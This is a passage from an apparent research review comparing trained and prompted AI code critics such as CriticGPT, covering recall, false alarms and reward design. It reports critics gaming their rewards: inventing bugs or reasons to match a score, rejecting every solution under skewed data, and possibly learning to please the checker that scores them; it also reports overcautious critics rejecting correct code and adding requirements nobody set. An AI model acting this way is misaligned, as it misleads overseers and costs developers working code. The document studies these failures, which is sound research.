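| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Sonnet's recall was 26.4 points lower than GPT-5.6-terra's when only blocking findings were counted, but 24.6 points higher when all findings were counted. Sonnet had reported findings on most of the defective programs but had graded nearly all of those findings as advisory.

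Neither count shows which model is the better reviewer. When every finding counted, Sonnet caught more defects but raised more false alarms, and both models flagged defective programs a little under 1.8 times as often as correct ones. When only blocking findings counted, Sonnet flagged 4 of the 110 defective programs and 5 of the 150 correct ones, so its blocking findings barely distinguished the two groups. Those counts are too small to support much of a conclusion, but they don't look like those of a good reviewer that is merely cautious.

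The models' settings also exaggerated the 26.4-point gap. Dong's system ran Sonnet at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so its eight readings were nearly identical and the later ones added little. GPT-5.6-terra's readings varied, so each one could catch problems the earlier ones had missed. After a single reading, the gap was 10.1 points.

Dong also added one sentence to GPT-5.6-terra's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. On a smaller set of 56 defective programs, each read once, the model flagged 25 with the added sentence and 10 without it, a difference of 26.8 percentage points. The share of correct programs it flagged rose by 12.5 percentage points, but there was too little data to rule out no change.

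With eight readings of the full set, the sentence raised recall from 30.0% to 60.9% and the share of correct programs flagged from 16.0% to 36.7%. Putting these rates into the formulas above gives a rough idea of what changed:

| Instructions | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| With the added sentence | 0.62 | 0.03 |

The sentence doubled recall mostly by making the model report problems more readily. An evaluator who reported only recall could have presented the increase as a large gain in ability. It is also unclear whether the extra flags were useful. When the model that wrote the code revised it once in response to the review, the share of programs passing the hidden tests rose by 5.4 percentage points, which could be chance.

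A different change to the instructions made a critic less likely to report problems, but also better at telling defective programs from correct ones. Dong had GPT-5.6-terra check scientific programs that each carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the model flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. It flagged some correct programs for not solving the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the description around the step, the model flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

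The model became more cautious, but it also seems to have become better at telling the two groups apart, since *d*′ rose from 0.67 to 0.97 by the same formulas. Knowing what the code was supposed to do probably explains the improvement, and a prompt that only asks for caution wouldn't provide that information.

### Evidence that training does more

Greater caution alone should have raised CriticGPT's precision and lowered its recall. On detected bugs, this is roughly how it differed from the production ChatGPT, but not from the version of ChatGPT that McAleese and colleagues had trained for a similar length of time. CriticGPT (RL only) had both higher precision and higher recall than that version.

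This is the clearest evidence in the CriticGPT paper against the third view, because more caution can't explain a rise in both. But the researchers tested the less-trained ChatGPT with only one prompt, so the evidence isn't conclusive. A model can perform below its own best curve with a poorly suited prompt, and they didn't try asking ChatGPT for fewer, more certain comments or for more comments.

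With the search added, CriticGPT's critiques of detected bugs were also more comprehensive than the production ChatGPT's and contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. This advantage could have come from the search and the reward model instead of the critic's own training, so the researchers gave ChatGPT both. ChatGPT became more comprehensive but never reached high precision.

Choosing among ChatGPT's critiques with a trained reward model therefore didn't make them match CriticGPT's, but two limitations of the search may have worsened ChatGPT's results. Even at the shortest setting, ChatGPT's critiques averaged four comments, twice as many as CriticGPT's. The search also chose between whole critiques, so it couldn't delete one false comment from an otherwise good critique. Telling ChatGPT to report only the two problems it was most certain of might have achieved higher precision, but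 McAleese and colleagues didn't test this.

For OpenAI's later reviewers, Trębacz and colleagues did vary the instructions, giving GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex guidelines with different levels of caution and plotting the resulting precision and recall. GPT-5.1-Codex did better on both. Their description doesn't make clear whether both models had the same access to the repository and the same supporting software. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.1-Codex on much more than code review. Still, unlike the comment ratings for GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex, this result shows that a more cautious prompt for GPT-5 wouldn't have closed the gap.

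Depending on the reward, training can also mainly change how readily a critic reports a problem, as the third view holds. Xi and colleagues rewarded critics based on the results of revisions, without scoring the verdicts themselves. Each critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind, as would be expected if training had changed how readily it reported problems. Directly rewarding correct verdicts improved judgment of both kinds.

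Reinforcement learning also improved both kinds of verdict in SWE-CRITIX, Hu and Chong's critic of coding agents. By the formulas above, its *d*′ rose from about 0.7 to 1.4 and its *c* from about 0.1 to 0.3, so it became much better at telling failures from successes and somewhat more cautious.

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by measuring how well a critic ranks its findings. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen good finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, and making the critic more or less cautious doesn't change its AUROC. In *CIVER* (2026), a trained filter for review comments had a higher AUROC than a prompted GPT-5.6 at predicting which comments asked for a change to the code.

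On a separate benchmark, the filter cut false alarms from 2.14 to 1.65 per code change. Its AUROC there was only 0.60, so it often ranked a bad comment above a good one. Some of the reduction in false alarms probably came from letting fewer comments through. The improvement in ranking is evidence against the third view, but the improvement is modest.

These results suggest that caution explains part of CriticGPT's advantage over the production ChatGPT and that good instructions could have reproduced that part. They don't support the claim that training adds only caution. Xi and colleagues' experiments suggest that a developer who wants more than caution should check that the reward penalises both false alarms and missed problems.

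### When a finding is worth reporting

How cautious a critic should be depends on what its mistakes cost. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the expected benefit of a finding against the time somebody spends checking it and the damage done if it is wrong:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

If *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, the result is positive when

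$$p > \frac{C_{\text{checking}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

Suppose that checking a finding takes 5 minutes and that a false alarm wastes another 15, perhaps because the programmer starts changing code that was fine. If catching the bug now would save 60 minutes later, the critic should report the finding whenever *p* is above (5 + 15) / (60 + 15), or about 27%. If catching it would save only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to (5 + 15) / (10 + 15), or 80%.

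| Invented example | Time saved if correct | Report above | Average gain from a finding that is 50% likely to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 60 minutes | 27% | 17.5 minutes |
| Minor bug | 10 minutes | 80% | −7.5 minutes |
| Typo in a comment | 1 minute | Never | −12 minutes |

For the typo, the average is 0.5 × 1 − 5 − 0.5 × 15 = −12 minutes. Even a comment that is certain to be correct loses 4 minutes, because checking it takes 5 minutes and catching the typo saves only 1. This is why Trębacz and colleagues consider some accurate comments on style worse than no comment.

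The right threshold therefore varies between findings in the same review, and a general instruction to be conservative can't account for that. A critic that reported only what it was 80% sure of would leave out many serious bugs that were worth a five-minute check. Anthropic recommends telling the model to report everything, with a confidence level and an estimated severity for each finding, and filtering the list in a separate step. If the model must filter its own findings, Anthropic advises describing the threshold concretely, for example as any bug that could cause a test to fail, instead of asking for "important" problems.

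How much false alarms matter also depends on who uses the critique. When OpenAI trains models to write code, its automated checks can be over-sensitive because no programmer has to read every false alarm. A reviewer that people use every day has to be more selective, or they will stop reading its comments. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker used for both purposes could fail at both, and they treat training the reviewer as a separate task.

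CriticGPT's training did not specify how many false claims were acceptable in exchange for finding a real bug, so the reward model learned this tradeoff from the contractors' overall ratings. A team that weighs missed bugs and false claims differently can adjust for that afterwards with the search settings or instructions.

The rule also works only if the critic's confidence is accurate. Suppose a critic is 85% confident in its findings of minor bugs, above the 80% threshold, but only half of them are correct. Reporting each one then wastes 7.5 minutes on average. An instruction can set the threshold, but it can't ensure that the critic's confidence matches how often it is right.

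## Why critics invent bugs, and whether training or prompting reduces it

In the CriticGPT study, human reviewers reported the fewest hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, and prompted ChatGPT reported the most. CriticGPT reported substantially fewer than ChatGPT but many more than people. McAleese and colleagues show the rates in a bar chart without exact figures, and describe CriticGPT's as "still quite high". OpenAI acknowledged that hallucinated problems sometimes misled its trainers into labelling answers wrongly.

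Some of the difference probably comes from length. The rates count critiques with at least one fake problem, so a critic that makes more comments has more chances to slip up. If each comment has a probability *q* of being false, independently of the others, then the probability that a critique with *n* comments contains a false one is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If *q*, the chance that a comment describes an invented bug, is 10% and comments are independent, the chance that a critique contains at least one invented bug is 10% with one comment, 34% with four and 47% with six. ChatGPT's critiques were generally longer than CriticGPT's, averaging six comments to CriticGPT's four at the same search setting, and contractors made fewer comments alone than with a model's help. ChatGPT, CriticGPT and contractors working alone could therefore have quite different rates of critiques with invented bugs, even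 if their individual comments were equally reliable.

### A claim that is hard to check

The CriticGPT paper includes a critique with a hallucinated bug. The task was to write two Python functions, one to encrypt a string with a given key and one to decrypt it. The solution came from a participant in the study by Perry and colleagues. It used a form of encryption that also produces an authentication tag, a short code that reveals whether anyone has altered the message. CriticGPT made two specific comments:

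- The code imports the encryption library PyCryptodome under the name `Crypto` instead of the library's preferred name, `Cryptodome`, which risks a clash with an older, insecure library.
- The code ignores the authentication tag, so it can't verify that the message is intact.

McAleese and colleagues write that at least one of the comments is hallucinated, but don't say which. The comment about the tag is correct. The comment about the library is at least partly false, because PyCryptodome normally uses the name `Crypto`, and `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate version of the package. Installing both libraries can cause a clash, so the comment combines a real risk with a made-up preference.

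A rater would probably have to read the library's documentation to discover this. A rater who didn't might score the comment highly because it is specific and sounds expert, and the reward model would then learn to favour similar comments. Inserting a known bug only partly solves the problem, because the rater still has to verify each of the other comments.

Suppose that a false comment raises a critique's rating by 1 point if the rater believes it and lowers the rating by 2 points if the rater doesn't. If the rater believes it with probability *u*, its average effect on the rating is

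$$u \times 1 - (1 - u) \times 2 = 3u - 2$$

This is positive when *u* is above two thirds. With these invented numbers, training would discourage the false claims that raters catch more than a third of the time and encourage the rest. That may be why CriticGPT's rate fell but stayed high, though this is only a guess.

### Correct verdicts with invented reasons

Many later critics learn from verdicts instead of ratings. The critic explains what is wrong with a solution and says whether it is correct, but only the verdict affects the reward. This avoids the problem of raters who believe false claims, but a critic can still give the right verdict for a bad reason. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers classified 30% to 75% of a weaker judge's correct rejections as lucky, meaning that the judge hadn't done the work to justify them.

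Unbalanced training data makes this worse. If 80% of the training solutions are wrong, a critic that rejects everything gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique to Verify* that a critic trained on mostly wrong solutions to mathematics problems tended to call every solution wrong, so they balanced the right and wrong solutions. Balancing removes the advantage of rejecting everything, but it doesn't penalise a critic for giving a false reason when it correctly rejects a solution.

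Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, added such a penalty. They work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they trained a critic to check mathematical proofs. A model wrote proofs for problems from mathematics contests, and mathematicians gave a sample of the proofs a score of 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The critic had to list a proof's problems and predict its score. If the experts' score was *s* and the critic predicted *s*′, the critic received

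$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that it followed the required format. With this reward, a critic could invent a fatal error in a flawed proof, give the proof a 0, and receive full marks. Another critic that found the real error but considered it minor would get only half.

To fix this, mathematicians scored a set of the critic's analyses according to whether the reported problems existed and justified the predicted score. The researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to give these quality scores. They then trained the critic again with a combined reward:

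$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. Suppose a proof has one fatal error, in step 3:

| Invented example | Score reward | Quality of the analysis | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the error in step 3, gives the proof 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents an error in step 7, gives the proof 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
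| Finds the error but calls it minor, gives the proof 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. The change apparently made the critic's reasons more truthful.

However, the meta-verifier provided both the training reward and the scores used to evaluate the critic, so the critic may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier accepts. Scores from mathematicians would be better evidence. Some indirect support comes from the automatic labels that Shao and colleagues later gave to new proofs. They generated several analyses of each proof and kept a reported problem only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. These labels agreed well with expert judgements and replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training.

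Checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, and the method relies on this. Prompted systems can do the same. Anthropic's Code Review and DoorDash's two-stage reviewer, for example, check findings before showing them to anyone. Shao and colleagues didn't compare their critic with such a system, so their result shows that the choice of reward matters, but not that training works better than a second prompted pass.

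*EnGRICH* (2026) describes a checker that compares a critique with a fixed list of points and marks each point as matched, missing or contradicted. This checker can catch a critic that gets a listed point wrong, but it has no category for an invented problem unrelated to the list.

### Learning to find bugs in correct code

The hallucination rates in the CriticGPT paper come from code with at least one known bug, so they don't measure how often a critic invents bugs in correct code. FSBS could increase that rate, because it forces the model to quote a passage and comment on it even when nothing is wrong.

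Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, measured something close to this in models that repair code. They trained three Qwen models on programs with a one-line bug and rewarded each repair that passed the program's tests. Every training program had a bug, and unnecessary changes cost nothing as long as the tests passed. The researchers then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. The table shows how often each model left the code alone:

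| Model | Before training | Trained on test results alone | PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| 9 billion parameters | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 27 billion parameters | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

Training on test results alone made all three models more likely to change correct code. PreciseCoder's reward also depends on which lines a model edits. Precision is the share of edited lines that were needed for the repair, recall is the share of bugs repaired, and F1 combines them. Before some rescaling during training, the reward is

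$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{tests passed} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times F_1$$

If a model fixes a one-line bug but also rewrites four other lines, its precision is 1/5 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 1/3 and the reward is about 0.78. Changing only the faulty line would earn 1. If the reward depended only on the tests, both repairs would earn 1.

Training seems to have made PreciseCoder better at considering a possible bug and rejecting it. On the correct programs, the 9-billion-parameter version proposed 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words of reasoning, compared with 4.7 before training and 10.8 after training on test results alone. It was also more likely to leave a program unchanged when it had proposed more bugs. PreciseCoder never saw a correct program in training, so it hadn't simply learned to leave some programs alone.

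A model that changes correct code hasn't necessarily hallucinated a bug, since the edit may be a harmless rewrite. After training on test results alone, the 9-billion-parameter model changed more correct programs than before but broke fewer of them (11.4%, down from 18.7%). A request to fix a program also implies that it has a bug, so the same models might invent fewer problems if asked neutrally whether the code was correct.

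Zhan and colleagues gave prompted frontier models the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol left 48.0% of the correct programs alone, about the same share as the PreciseCoder models, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro left only 31.0% and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 22.1%. Small models with the right training can therefore match one of the best general models on this test, though even the best result was leaving only about half of the correct programs alone.

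Some of what PreciseCoder learned can help another model when included in its prompt. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the small model's reasoning about each buggy program, the share of its edits that were necessary rose from 61.5% to 66.1%.

### When a more detailed prompt makes matters worse

A natural way to make a prompted critic more careful is to ask it to justify its verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that this often has the opposite effect. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked five models whether each program met its requirements. The models couldn't run the code. The simplest prompt asked for a yes or no, a longer one added an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. These are the results on HumanEval, one of their three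 sets of tasks:

| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
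| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o caught the four buggy programs it had previously accepted, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. The effect on Gemini was smaller. By the signal detection formulas above, its *d*′ stayed at about 2.0 while *c* fell from −0.36 to −0.59, so the prompt mostly made it more likely to report problems.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. All three required the verdict first, so a model couldn't use its written explanation to reach one. The longest prompt also required further work only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that something needed fixing. Asking a model to work through the code before giving a verdict might well have a different effect. The models are also old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

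Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the false rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example to prove it. In 14% it added a requirement that wasn't in the task, and in 13% it claimed an error at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step early. Complaints about style and speed were rare, so most of the reasons were hallucinated bugs.

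CriticGPT sometimes added requirements too. In another published sample, it criticised an encryption function for not handling non-string input, although the task specified a string.

Even when GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation named the right type of bug only 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. GPT-4o also judged whether each explanation named the right type, so these figures are approximate. A programmer who trusted a wrong explanation would know the code had a bug but might look for it in the wrong place.

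Running the code worked better than asking for more explanation. Jin and Chen tested both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If the original passed and the fix either behaved the same way or broke something, they overruled the model's rejection. Averaged over the five models, this cut the share of correct HumanEval programs that were rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the number of buggy programs accepted rose only slightly. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which come close to defining what counts as correct. Reviewers of new code rarely have tests that good, so they would probably benefit less.

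### When a true comment is still unwelcome

A hallucinated bug is false whoever reads the critique, but whether a true comment is a nitpick depends on what the team wants. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied how developers on 239 open-source projects replied to 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit's reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. They rejected comments for these reasons:

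| Reason | Share of rejected comments |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had deliberately chosen a simpler or less polished solution | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred a different style | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the scope of the change | 10.0% |
| Somebody had already dealt with the problem or was doing so | 4.7% |

About 42% of the rejected comments were technically valid but unwanted. In one case, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a function, and the developer replied that the team didn't intend to have any during the prototype phase, which a critic couldn't have learned from the function itself. Over the two years of the study, rejections shifted from invalid comments toward unwanted ones. This would be consistent with models improving at reading code but not at identifying what each team wanted.

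The overall rejection rate may be too high because Lin and colleagues included only comments that received a reply, about 9% of the CodeRabbit comments they had collected from these projects. A developer who agrees with a comment may fix the code without replying.

The researchers also tested whether a model could predict that a developer would reject a comment, so that a filter could remove it beforehand. They labelled 297 comments by hand for the test. GPT-5.1 labelled the other 30,776 for training, with access to the developers' replies, and its labels agreed substantially with the researchers' on the hand-labelled sample. The models being tested saw only the comment, sometimes with the code change:

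| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 54–63% | 3–15% | 6–24% |
| CodeLlama-70B, prompted (best result) | 52% | 84% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained (best result) | 68% | 87% | 76% |

GPT-5.1 both made the labels and was tested on predicting them, but it saw the developers' replies only when labeling. Without the replies, it rarely predicted a rejection, which is the main reason its F1 was very low. Its precision was 5 to 14 points below that of the best trained Qwen model, while its recall was at least 72 points below.

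F1 also makes the trained models look better than they are. If developers rejected the test comments at the overall rate of 56.3%, a program that always predicted rejection would have an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.563 \times 1}{0.563 + 1} \approx 72\%$$

The best trained model beat this by only four points, and several others fell below it. If developers rejected comments at the same rate, filtering 100 comments with the best model would remove about 49 of the 56 they would reject, but also about 23 of the 44 they would accept or discuss, which is roughly half of the useful comments.

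The trained models also had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from thousands of replies on the same projects, while GPT-5.1 received no examples of what those teams had accepted or rejected. Prompting could partly make up for this, so a fairer test would put each project's guidelines and some of its past replies in GPT-5.1's prompt.

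## Whether the gains reach natural errors, hard problems and human reviewers

CriticGPT's clearest advantage was on short Python programs with bugs that contractors had inserted. In practice, a critic has to find mistakes that models make on their own, including some that are very hard to spot, and its critiques have to help a person judge the answer. Researchers have tested these abilities much less thoroughly.

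### Inserted and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on two sets of bugs, which differ in more than where the bugs came from:

| | Inserted bugs | Detected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A contractor's edit to ChatGPT's code | ChatGPT's own mistake |
| Usual condition for inclusion | A critic missed it at least once in three attempts | A rater noticed it and described it clearly |
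| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |

The researchers judged difficulty by how often human-written critiques were comprehensive, and the critiques were comprehensive more often for code with detected bugs. This is to be expected, since a rater had already found every one of those bugs. It also means that neither set contains natural errors that raters miss, which are the errors they most need a critic to find.

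The models' lead over people was much smaller on detected bugs than on inserted ones. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time, equivalent to an Elo lead of over 240 points. On detected bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 90 points. Some of this drop is probably because people did better on the detected bugs, which were easier, and not because the critics did worse.

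Comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT avoids that problem, and CriticGPT (RL only) also had a larger advantage over ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on detected bugs. The researchers attribute this to CriticGPT having learned to omit some types of error because they were rare among the inserted bugs. However, they counted how often a critique mentioned the specified bug for inserted bugs, and how often it was comprehensive for detected bugs. A critique can mention the specified bug without being comprehensive, so the different measures may explain some of the gap.

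The gains partly transferred to detected bugs, where CriticGPT outperformed the less-trained ChatGPT, and the FSBS search generally improved results on both sets. The bug finder that Feng and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern. It caught up with a frontier model on familiar bugs but only narrowed the gap on unfamiliar ones.

Training critics on developers' reactions to review comments on ordinary code could reduce the need for inserted bugs. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tracked how developers on public GitHub projects responded to AI reviewers' comments. They then trained an open 7-billion-parameter model to prefer comments that developers had acted on over those they had ignored. Training raised the model's F1 by 3.3 points when it was given the whole code change. When trained with the labels swapped, to prefer ignored comments, it scored 6 to 9 points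 lower than with the real labels. A critic can therefore learn from developers' reactions, although the gain over the untrained model was small.

### Answers that raters had called flawless

The CriticGPT team also looked for natural errors that raters had missed. They ran CriticGPT (RL only) on many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code, so they were unlike the critic's training data. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique.

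In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. The critic found hundreds of errors this way. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

It would be wrong to conclude that critiques make people four times as good at finding errors, because the two groups of answers weren't selected alike. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic reports a problem in a share *r* of all the answers, the share of all answers in which it finds a confirmed, substantial problem is

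$$0.24 \times r$$

The paper doesn't give *r*, but the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of answers in which the critic reports a problem | Confirmed problems, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 24% |

If people reviewed only 25% of the answers, the critic would find about as many bad answers as a second rating of every answer, and would still save a lot of work.

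The comparison also doesn't show how much the critic helped by choosing the right answers to review and how much by explaining what was wrong with them. A critic that flagged suspicious answers without giving a reason could also raise the rate above 6%. And a confident critique might persuade some reviewers to lower a rating unfairly. A better test would use only answers the critic had flagged and show the critique to half of the reviewers.

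The reward model also helped the researchers choose answers. When they prioritized answers whose critiques it scored highly, they found problems more often and saw fewer hallucinated ones.

The audit is good evidence that a critic trained mostly on code can find errors elsewhere, but it didn't compare the critic with prompted ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that critique training was necessary. General models can also write useful reviews outside code. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how a frontier model, working in several stages with coding and web search tools, reviewed papers submitted to AAAI-26, an AI conference. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the survey was optional, and it measured opinions of the reviews, not whether they improved decisions about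 the papers.

### Competition programming

In most of their experiments, McAleese and colleagues assumed that critiques catching more problems would lead to better ratings. They tested this assumption directly on competition programming problems, where tests can determine which solution is right.

Contractors saw two ChatGPT solutions to a hard problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with one critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. The critiques improved it slightly, but the difference was not significant and could easily be chance.

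McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little compute compared with the process that produced the solutions. If ChatGPT solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it needs on average

$$\frac{1}{p}$$

attempts to produce one correct solution. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, that is 100 attempts, but the critic had only one attempt at each solution. A critic of about the same ability as the model that failed 99 times may well not see why a particular attempt failed. The researchers did not study in any depth whether more compute for the critic would have helped.

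The set-up may have made the contractor's task harder. A passing solution contains no bug that the tests can detect, so if the critic reports a serious error in both solutions, the report about the passing one is probably false. The contractor then has to work out which critique to believe without being able to run either program.

Later work with AI models as judges fits this explanation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that on code and logic tasks, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Three of the five pairs of models met these conditions. In the other two, the judges checked much less once they had a critic's argument to read, and the critic didn't help. When a critic did help, a single critique provided most of the gain of a longer exchange.

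The CriticGPT experiment shows that a critic can help on ordinary code but stop helping on problems near the limit of what the underlying model can solve. The critic was an early version about the size of GPT-4, used without the FSBS search, so the result may not hold for current critics. The experiment didn't include a prompted critic, so it is no evidence that prompting would have worked better.

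### People working with CriticGPT

Contractors reviewed code with detected bugs, some starting from CriticGPT's critique and others working alone. In blind comparisons, other contractors preferred the critiques written with CriticGPT's help 60.4% of the time (69% confidence interval, 58.0% to 62.8%).

OpenAI announced that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That is about 10 percentage points above the 50% expected if the help had made no difference, and is equivalent to an Elo lead of about 73 points. People often misread the result as saying that CriticGPT made reviewers 60% better, and OpenAI invited this mistake with its wording.

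The figure also doesn't show how much better the assisted critiques were. Because ties count as half a win, contractors could have preferred the assisted critique in 20.8% of comparisons and called the rest ties:

$$0.208 + \frac{0.792}{2} = 0.604$$

They could also have had a strong preference in every comparison and chosen the assisted critique 60.4% of the time.

Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unassisted people 62.8% of the time, slightly more often than they preferred the teams'. Jain and colleagues cite this as a case in which a team of a person and an AI did no better than the AI alone.

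The people did improve CriticGPT's critiques by removing false or trivial comments. The teams' critiques contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone. No setting of the FSBS search produced as few spurious claims as the teams did at a similar level of comprehensiveness.

McAleese and colleagues didn't give any contractors critiques from prompted ChatGPT, so nobody knows how much CriticGPT's training helped the people using it. The 2022 experiment with summaries also lacked this comparison. CriticGPT's critiques were better than ChatGPT's, so they would probably also be more helpful. But the benefit could be smaller than the difference in critique quality suggests, since contractors can delete many of ChatGPT's extra false comments. It could also be larger if sorting through those comments leaves less time to look for bugs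 that ChatGPT missed.

### Later trials with human judges

More recent trials also lack that comparison, but they show that the form of the help matters a lot. Jain and colleagues trained a fact-checking assistant, then tested which parts of its output helped people most on 280 sentences where the assistant's verdict was uncertain. Showing people only the search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy was not significantly higher than without the assistant.

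The assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped people when the assistant was right but misled them when it was wrong. When people saw only the evidence, they improved from 71.3% to 79.3% if the assistant's verdict was right and did no worse if it was wrong. A critique resembles the reasoning and verdicts more than the evidence, because it tells the reader what to conclude. These results suggest that a critic might help more by quoting the relevant documentation or providing a failing test than by asserting that the code has a bug.

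Jain and colleagues did get better results by combining people and the AI. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was high, and otherwise used a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But in a later round, when the raters had had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

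Prompted models with no special training can also help people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Some then read a short debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended a different statement, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

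The effect of debate may be smaller than it looks. People in the debate group started below 50%, so answering at random would have raised their score too. The single adviser also had to defend an assigned statement, true or not, unlike a critic that reports what it identifies as wrong. Still, the trial suggests that people who must rely on a prompted model may do better with two opposing arguments than with one.

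As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a trained or a prompted critic. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by repeating the CriticGPT team experiment with a third group that starts from the prompted model's critiques. They would need to measure whether people reach the right verdict, as well as which critiques other people prefer.

### What developers do with OpenAI's reviewer

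OpenAI's code reviewer provides evidence from everyday use. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Other groups have measured the same product differently. Zhao, writing for Cursor, which sells a competing reviewer, used an AI judge to check whether developers on public projects had addressed each comment before merging the change. Zhang and colleagues also used an AI judge, but left out changes where nobody commented or committed code after the review, and averaged the results for each change.

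| Measurement of the Codex reviewer | Comments that developers acted on |
|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex-written changes | 46% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, human-written changes | 53% |
| Zhao, public projects | 45% |
| Zhang and colleagues, public projects with a human response | 67% |

Zhao's figure is close to OpenAI's own, which is reassuring because the two companies have opposite commercial interests. Zhang and colleagues' figure is higher at least partly because they left out changes that nobody followed up. They also estimate that the reviewer had raised only 34% of the problems that developers went on to fix. That estimate excludes bugs that everybody missed.

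Whether developers act on a comment doesn't prove whether it was right. In a separate check by Zhang and colleagues, experts judged 150 comments from 11 AI reviewers and found that 60.7% identified real problems. Developers tended to act on a larger share of comments from the reviewers that the experts found more accurate.

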